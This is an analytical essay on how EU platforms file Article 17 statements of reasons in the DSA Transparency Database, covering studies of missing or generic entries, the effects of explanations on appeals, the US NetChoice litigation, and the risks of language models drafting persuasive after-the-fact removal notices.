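The form has 35 fields, and a platform fills in many of them by choosing from a list. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to the database, requires platforms to select the type of restriction, the countries it covers and a category of violation. They must also state whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

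Platforms enter the reasons themselves in text boxes. One allows 5,000 characters for the facts the platform relied on. When a platform cites a breach of its terms, two more boxes allow 500 characters for the contractual ground and 2,000 to explain why the content is incompatible with it. The whole statement drafted for Case A in the previous section would fit in the box for facts, so the form has enough room for good reasons. But it does not ensure that platforms give them, as a possible entry for Case A shows.

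| Field | Entry for Case A |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content |
| Ground | Content incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Category | Illegal or harmful speech |
| Source | Own voluntary initiative |
| Detected by software | Yes |
| Decision | Fully automated |
| Contractual ground | "Hate speech policy" |
| Facts relied on | "The post contained hate speech." |
| Why the content breaks the terms | "Our policy does not allow hate speech." |

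The platform completed every required field. If someone else had used the same slur against a neighbour, the platform could have filed the same entry with different dates and a different reference number. A researcher with both entries could not tell which removal was wrong.

The Commission revised the form on 1 July 2025 so that its categories would match those in the periodic reports that platforms publish. It added categories for cyber violence and consumer information, and renamed "Scope of platform service" as "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". It also changed the optional keyword "Hate speech" to "Illegal incitement to violence and hatred based on protected characteristics". This makes posts like the user's harder to classify, because many platforms ban slurs that are lawful, and the new keyword does not describe those bans.

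The public entry also contains less than the user's notice should. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms must remove personal data, and the database includes neither the restricted content nor the ways to challenge the decision. Researchers can download each daily file for 18 months before the Commission archives it. A lighter version of these files keeps the labels but omits the fields for facts and explanations.

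The database is mostly about things other than speech, such as product listings. In an undated count on its home page, the European Commission reports 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over six months, with 43 per cent of the decisions fully automated. The most common category is the catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms, followed by prohibited products and consumer information. Online shops probably account for many of these statements. Removing a listing for an unsafe toaster usually takes less explaining than removing a post that quotes a slur, but both produce the same kind of entry.

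### Whether the entries match what platforms did

Even with these limits, the database has let outsiders see patterns they could not see before. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms filed between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. The platforms applied 99 per cent of their decisions uniformly across the European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported restrictions limited to particular countries. Automated decisions tended to be faster than manual ones and were less often limited in this way.

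Uniform enforcement makes sense when platforms apply their own terms, but it suits slurs less well, because a word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another. Researchers cannot use the database to tell whether platforms make more mistakes in smaller languages, partly because platforms do not have to record the language of a post.

These findings depend on the entries being accurate. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the database with platforms' transparency reports, which must include totals for the same restrictions. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) makes this comparison for Instagram. Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, but the database contained only 12.6 million for the same period. The fourth report listed 18.5 million, fewer than the 23.7 million in the database.

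Different definitions may explain part of this, since Instagram's reports refer to terminations and its database entries often refer to restrictions. But Sekwenz and colleagues also found that Instagram admits in its risk assessment to generating some of its database submissions afterwards from logs, rather than taking them directly from the moderation process. A log can be accurate, but text that software later assembles from it is weak evidence of what anyone considered at the time.

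Standard templates for the reports were supposed to make such comparisons easier. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the platforms' totals in the first reports to use these templates with all 630 million statements that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The table gives some of the paper's figures for restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative under their terms.

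| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Facebook's figures in its report and in the database are reasonably close. YouTube's report lists well over a hundred times as many restrictions as the database does. Since the database opened, X has filed statements only about illegal content. If it had removed the post in Case A under its hate speech rule, the removal would probably be missing from the database. X labelled nearly all of its roughly 220,000 entries as synthetic media, and claimed to have decided practically all of them without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible.

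The law requires platforms to file statements of reasons without undue delay. X's median delay was 30.9 days and TikTok's was 17.6, while LinkedIn and Snapchat filed almost immediately. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their entries as fully automated. This matters because knowing whether a decision was automated helps users decide how to complain.

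None of these gaps proves that users went without reasons, because a platform could send every user a proper notice and then fail to file it. The comparison also does not show which set of figures is right. But with tens of millions of restrictions missing from the database, a regulator could hardly use it to find out which platforms neglect Article 17.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger check. Regulators and approved researchers, who can request platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, could obtain the restricted posts, work out what each statement should have contained and compare it with what the platform filed. This could expose the mistake in Case A, which checking the entry alone could not. However, the proposal relies on AI to classify the posts, and a model that missed the exception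 for quoted slurs would make the same mistake as the platform.

### How often the entries explain the decision

Brandes studied the wording of statements of reasons. He put 396 platforms in random order and took one statement from each until he had 25, nearly all from 2 November 2026. A language model graded the text against written rules, and he checked its grades. In 18 of the 25 statements, nothing in the text boxes explained why the item broke the rule.

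The count depends on what qualifies as an explanation. One platform rejected a picture for a "Photo Quality Issue", which is narrower than "breach of terms", but the seller still could not tell whether the photo was blurred or too dark. Brandes' main count includes this as an explanation. On a stricter reading that requires a statement of fact about the particular item, 24 of the 25 failed. In the exception, the developer of a browser extension learned that the extension had requested two named permissions it did not use. That one-sentence explanation is a model of what Article 17 seems to require.

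Some entries were worse than generic. One had the French word for "empty" in the required field for facts. In another, the platform admitted copying a date from a different field so that the form would upload.

The study is small, and only one person checked the language model's grading. Even if every grade is right, the sample is small enough that the true share of platforms with this failing could be anywhere from about half to six in seven. The study also gives a small marketplace the same weight as Reddit. Still, its result fits earlier work. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites research in which nearly half the platforms supplied no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. Tessa and colleagues add that platforms rarely fill in the optional link to the rule they applied.

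Ranucci and colleagues suspect that the form itself encourages vagueness. They used GPT-4.1 to match passages from 447 policy documents of 31 large services to the database's categories. The catch-all category for other breaches of the terms received 21.4 per cent of the matches, more than any other. It often appeared alongside a specific category, although a catch-all should mostly apply where nothing else does.

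This result is weaker than it looks. When one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30 per cent of the model's matches to specific categories and 12 per cent of its matches to the catch-all agreed with those labels. Ranucci and colleagues rightly put more weight on the form's wording, which anyone can check. The catch-all has its own keywords for nudity and age limits, although other categories cover much of the same content. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the platform's terms, so a platform that picks the catch-all for the post in Case A files a true statement that gives the public almost no information.

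A better form would help researchers, but it would not oblige a platform to look at the user's sentence rejecting the slur. Article 17 already requires platforms to explain why the post broke the rule, and the form already has a box for the explanation, but the requirement is not enforced.

### Whether explanations change what users do

The best-known evidence that explanations matter comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of communities and decide whether to explain a removal. In 2019 Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations were associated with lower odds of later removals. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) summarises this work and notes that whether a human or a bot gave the explanation made no significant difference. In a companion survey of 907 users whose posts moderators had removed, those who received reasons were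 more likely to think the removal was fair.

The explanations were not randomly assigned, so communities that give them may also attract more cooperative users. Fewer removals also do not necessarily indicate success. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rule or learned to get around it.

Suppose the platform in Case A tells the user that it removed her post because of the slur, and from then on she avoids the word even when condemning it. Her later posts stay up, so a study would count the explanation as effective, even though the platform's mistake led her to give up something the rules allow.

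Experiments can control who gets an explanation. Gonçalves and colleagues tested reactions to removals among about 2,900 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, who saw no explanation, a link to the community guidelines or a specific explanation. Sending people to generic guidelines made the removal seem less fair, which suggests a problem for platforms whose notices do little more than cite their terms. *Who, Why, and How* contrasts this finding with evidence that transparent explanations improve trust. It also describes work by Molina and Sundar in which letting users give feedback increased their sense of control.

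These studies mostly measure how people feel about a decision. Helping people accept a decision is a legitimate purpose of giving reasons, and Elias LJ included it in his list. But a false explanation can also make people feel fairly treated if it is well written. Courts ask whether reasons let someone find and challenge a mistake, which neither satisfaction scores nor later removals measure.

### Individual reasons and system-wide error

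Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that the most important choices in moderation come before decisions about individual posts, when a company sets its thresholds, decides which languages to staff and designs its ranking. Lawyers tend to picture moderation as a series of small court cases, so they ask for notices and appeals. Correcting one post at a time doesn't change those earlier choices, and it can make a platform look accountable when it is not. Douek would rather have regulators examine how platforms plan, organise and check their moderation.

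Some invented figures show the force of this. Let *N* be the number of restrictions a day, *e* the share that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly restricted users who appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. The number of mistakes that appeals correct each day is

*N* × *e* × *a* × *s*.

If a platform imposes a million restrictions a day and 2 per cent are mistakes, it wrongly restricts 20,000 people a day. If 1 per cent of them appeal, appeals correct at most 200 of those mistakes and leave at least 19,800 in place. By cutting the error rate from 2 to 1.9 per cent, engineers would prevent 1,000 mistakes a day, including many that no one would have appealed.

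In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, six of the eight platforms reported that their software had a precision of 94 to 98 per cent, meaning that 2 to 6 per cent of the items it flagged did not break the rules. An error rate of 2 per cent is therefore at the low end of this range, although the platforms may not all have measured the same thing.

The assumption about appeals is probably too pessimistic. Users appeal roughly 1 per cent of all restrictions, judging by the 41 million appeals in an average half-year and the billions of statements in the database. But people who have suffered a mistake are surely more likely to appeal than spammers. The European Commission's figures show platforms reversing 30 per cent of the decisions users appealed. In the example, 10,000 appeals a day would lead to 3,000 reversals at that rate. If all of these were right, appeals would correct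 15 per cent of the mistakes rather than 1 per cent, but the mistakes affecting the other 17,000 people a day would still stand.

Douek is right that appeals cannot be the main way to control errors. But individual reasons can also help find errors that a system-wide check would miss, so the limits of appeals do not make them a distraction.

Suppose the platform audits a random 10,000 of its million daily restrictions. At five minutes each, this takes only about 104 eight-hour shifts, and it measures the overall error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Suppose also that 100 of the million restrictions are removals of posts like the one in Case A, with a slur in quotation marks, and that 90 of these removals are wrong. The audit sample will contain about one of them, so nobody will notice a pattern.

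The 90 people affected each day know what went wrong. If the notice is vague and 1 per cent of them appeal, the platform hears from about six a week, which is easy to overlook. If the notice mentions the exception for quoted slurs and 10 per cent appeal, it hears from about 63 a week, all making the same point. Engineers could then draw a special sample of posts with quoted slurs and measure the error rate properly. This works only if someone records why appeals succeed and tells the people who maintain the classifier.

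The Digital Services Act combines the two approaches. Besides statements of reasons, it requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to undergo independent audits. Sekwenz and colleagues propose linking these, so that a mismatch between a platform's reports and its database entries would count as a risk to investigate. Based on the arithmetic, a regulator with limited staff would do better to begin with audits for common errors, and with good notices for rare ones that nobody has thought to look for.

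### Whether the burden is too great

Writing a million statements a day by hand, at one minute each, would take 16,667 hours of work a day, or about 2,083 eight-hour shifts, which is twenty times the labour of the audit. The 26 million daily restrictions in the Transparency Database would take more than 54,000 shifts. No legislature could sensibly require this, and Article 17 does not, since it allows software to make the decision and write the statement.

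The number of reviewers a platform needs depends on how many restrictions require a person's attention. If one restricted post in a hundred raises a plausible exception, spending a minute on each of those would take about 21 shifts a day. A large platform could afford that many reviewers, but identifying those posts is itself a difficult classification problem.

In the United States, the argument about the burden of giving reasons is also about free speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content and required them to explain individual removals. Florida demanded a "thorough rationale" within seven days, with damages of up to $100,000 for a violation. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws with another industry group. It argued that the First Amendment protects moderation as a form of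 editorial judgment, and that having to justify every decision would discourage platforms from exercising that judgment.

In 2022, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether states may require platforms to explain why they remove posts. Both applied the rule that government may require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Eleventh Circuit thought Florida's requirement probably failed. It reasoned that because platforms remove enormous numbers of posts, a vague standard combined with heavy damages would push them to leave up content they would rather take down. The Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's requirement, holding that cost alone did not matter under the rule and that platforms had to show a burden on their speech rather than their operations.

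In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments without deciding whether an American state may require anything like Article 17. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, and neither lower court had properly considered everything the laws covered, which might include direct messages or online marketplaces as well as news feeds. The lower courts would have to ask, for each kind of service, whether the duty to explain unduly burdens expression. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit returned the Texas case to the trial court to establish the facts.

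European experience bears on those facts, but it supports both sides. Platforms have filed billions of statements and still moderate content, so a duty to send some explanation is clearly workable. But many of the statements are so generic that they are little evidence of how burdensome it would be to write good ones. Florida's law, which combines a vague standard with large damages, also seems much more likely to deter moderation than Article 17, under which Danny Mekić won no damages for X's failure to give him reasons.

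Platforms are private companies, which is a good reason not to apply all of administrative law to them but a weaker reason against a statutory duty to explain. Nobody expects a newspaper to explain why it rejected a letter, but American lenders are private too, and they already have such a duty. A duty to give reasons also leaves a platform free to choose its rules. The platform in Case A could ban the slur in all circumstances and say so. Under Article 17, however, it could not publish an exception for people who condemn the slur and then remove their posts without explaining why the exception did not apply.

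### What language-model drafting changes

A language model can write a specific notice in seconds. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per notice, a million notices a day would cost $1,000, while people would need 2,083 shifts to write them. Article 17 requires reasons to be as precise and specific as is "reasonably possible", and lower drafting costs make more specific reasons reasonably possible. That makes it hard for a platform to defend a generic notice by pointing to the number of posts it handles.

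The quality of the notices depends on when the platform brings in the model. Suppose the classifier removes the post in Case A and the model then drafts the statement. The model has access to the rule's exception and will probably write something about it, such as "your post did not clearly condemn the term". That would be an after-the-fact reason, and the platform would send a million of them a day, each more convincing than the old template and harder for the user to dispute.

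Trujillo and colleagues describe projects that use language models to link platforms' statements of reasons to particular clauses in their terms. Such a tool can help someone interpret a vague statement by suggesting which rule would fit the removal, but it cannot establish which rule the platform actually applied.

A persuasive notice can also do harm by discouraging appeals. In the example with 20,000 mistakes a day, suppose the new notices are so convincing that the share of wrongly restricted users who appeal falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Appeals would then correct at most 100 mistakes a day instead of 200. Complaints would fall, users might say in surveys that they felt better informed, and the platform could present all this as an improvement.

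The platform could instead have the model read the post, the rule and the exception before it removes anything, and let the model's answer stop the removal. If the model recognised 80 of the 90 wrongly flagged posts that quote the slur, the people who posted those 80 would not need a notice. For posts that were still removed, the notice could at least report a check that the system had actually made, although the platform would still have to test whether the model's stated rationale reflected how it reached its answer.

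A platform can test which kind of notice it has by randomly assigning different wordings and having people review a sample of the restrictions in each group, whether or not the users appealed. A good notice should make wrongly restricted users more likely to appeal without having the same effect on everyone else. If 5 per cent of wrongly restricted users appealed after the new notice, compared with 1 per cent after the old one, appeals could correct up to 1,000 mistakes a day instead of 200. If appeals fell equally among rightly and wrongly restricted users, the new notice would only be discouraging people from appealing.
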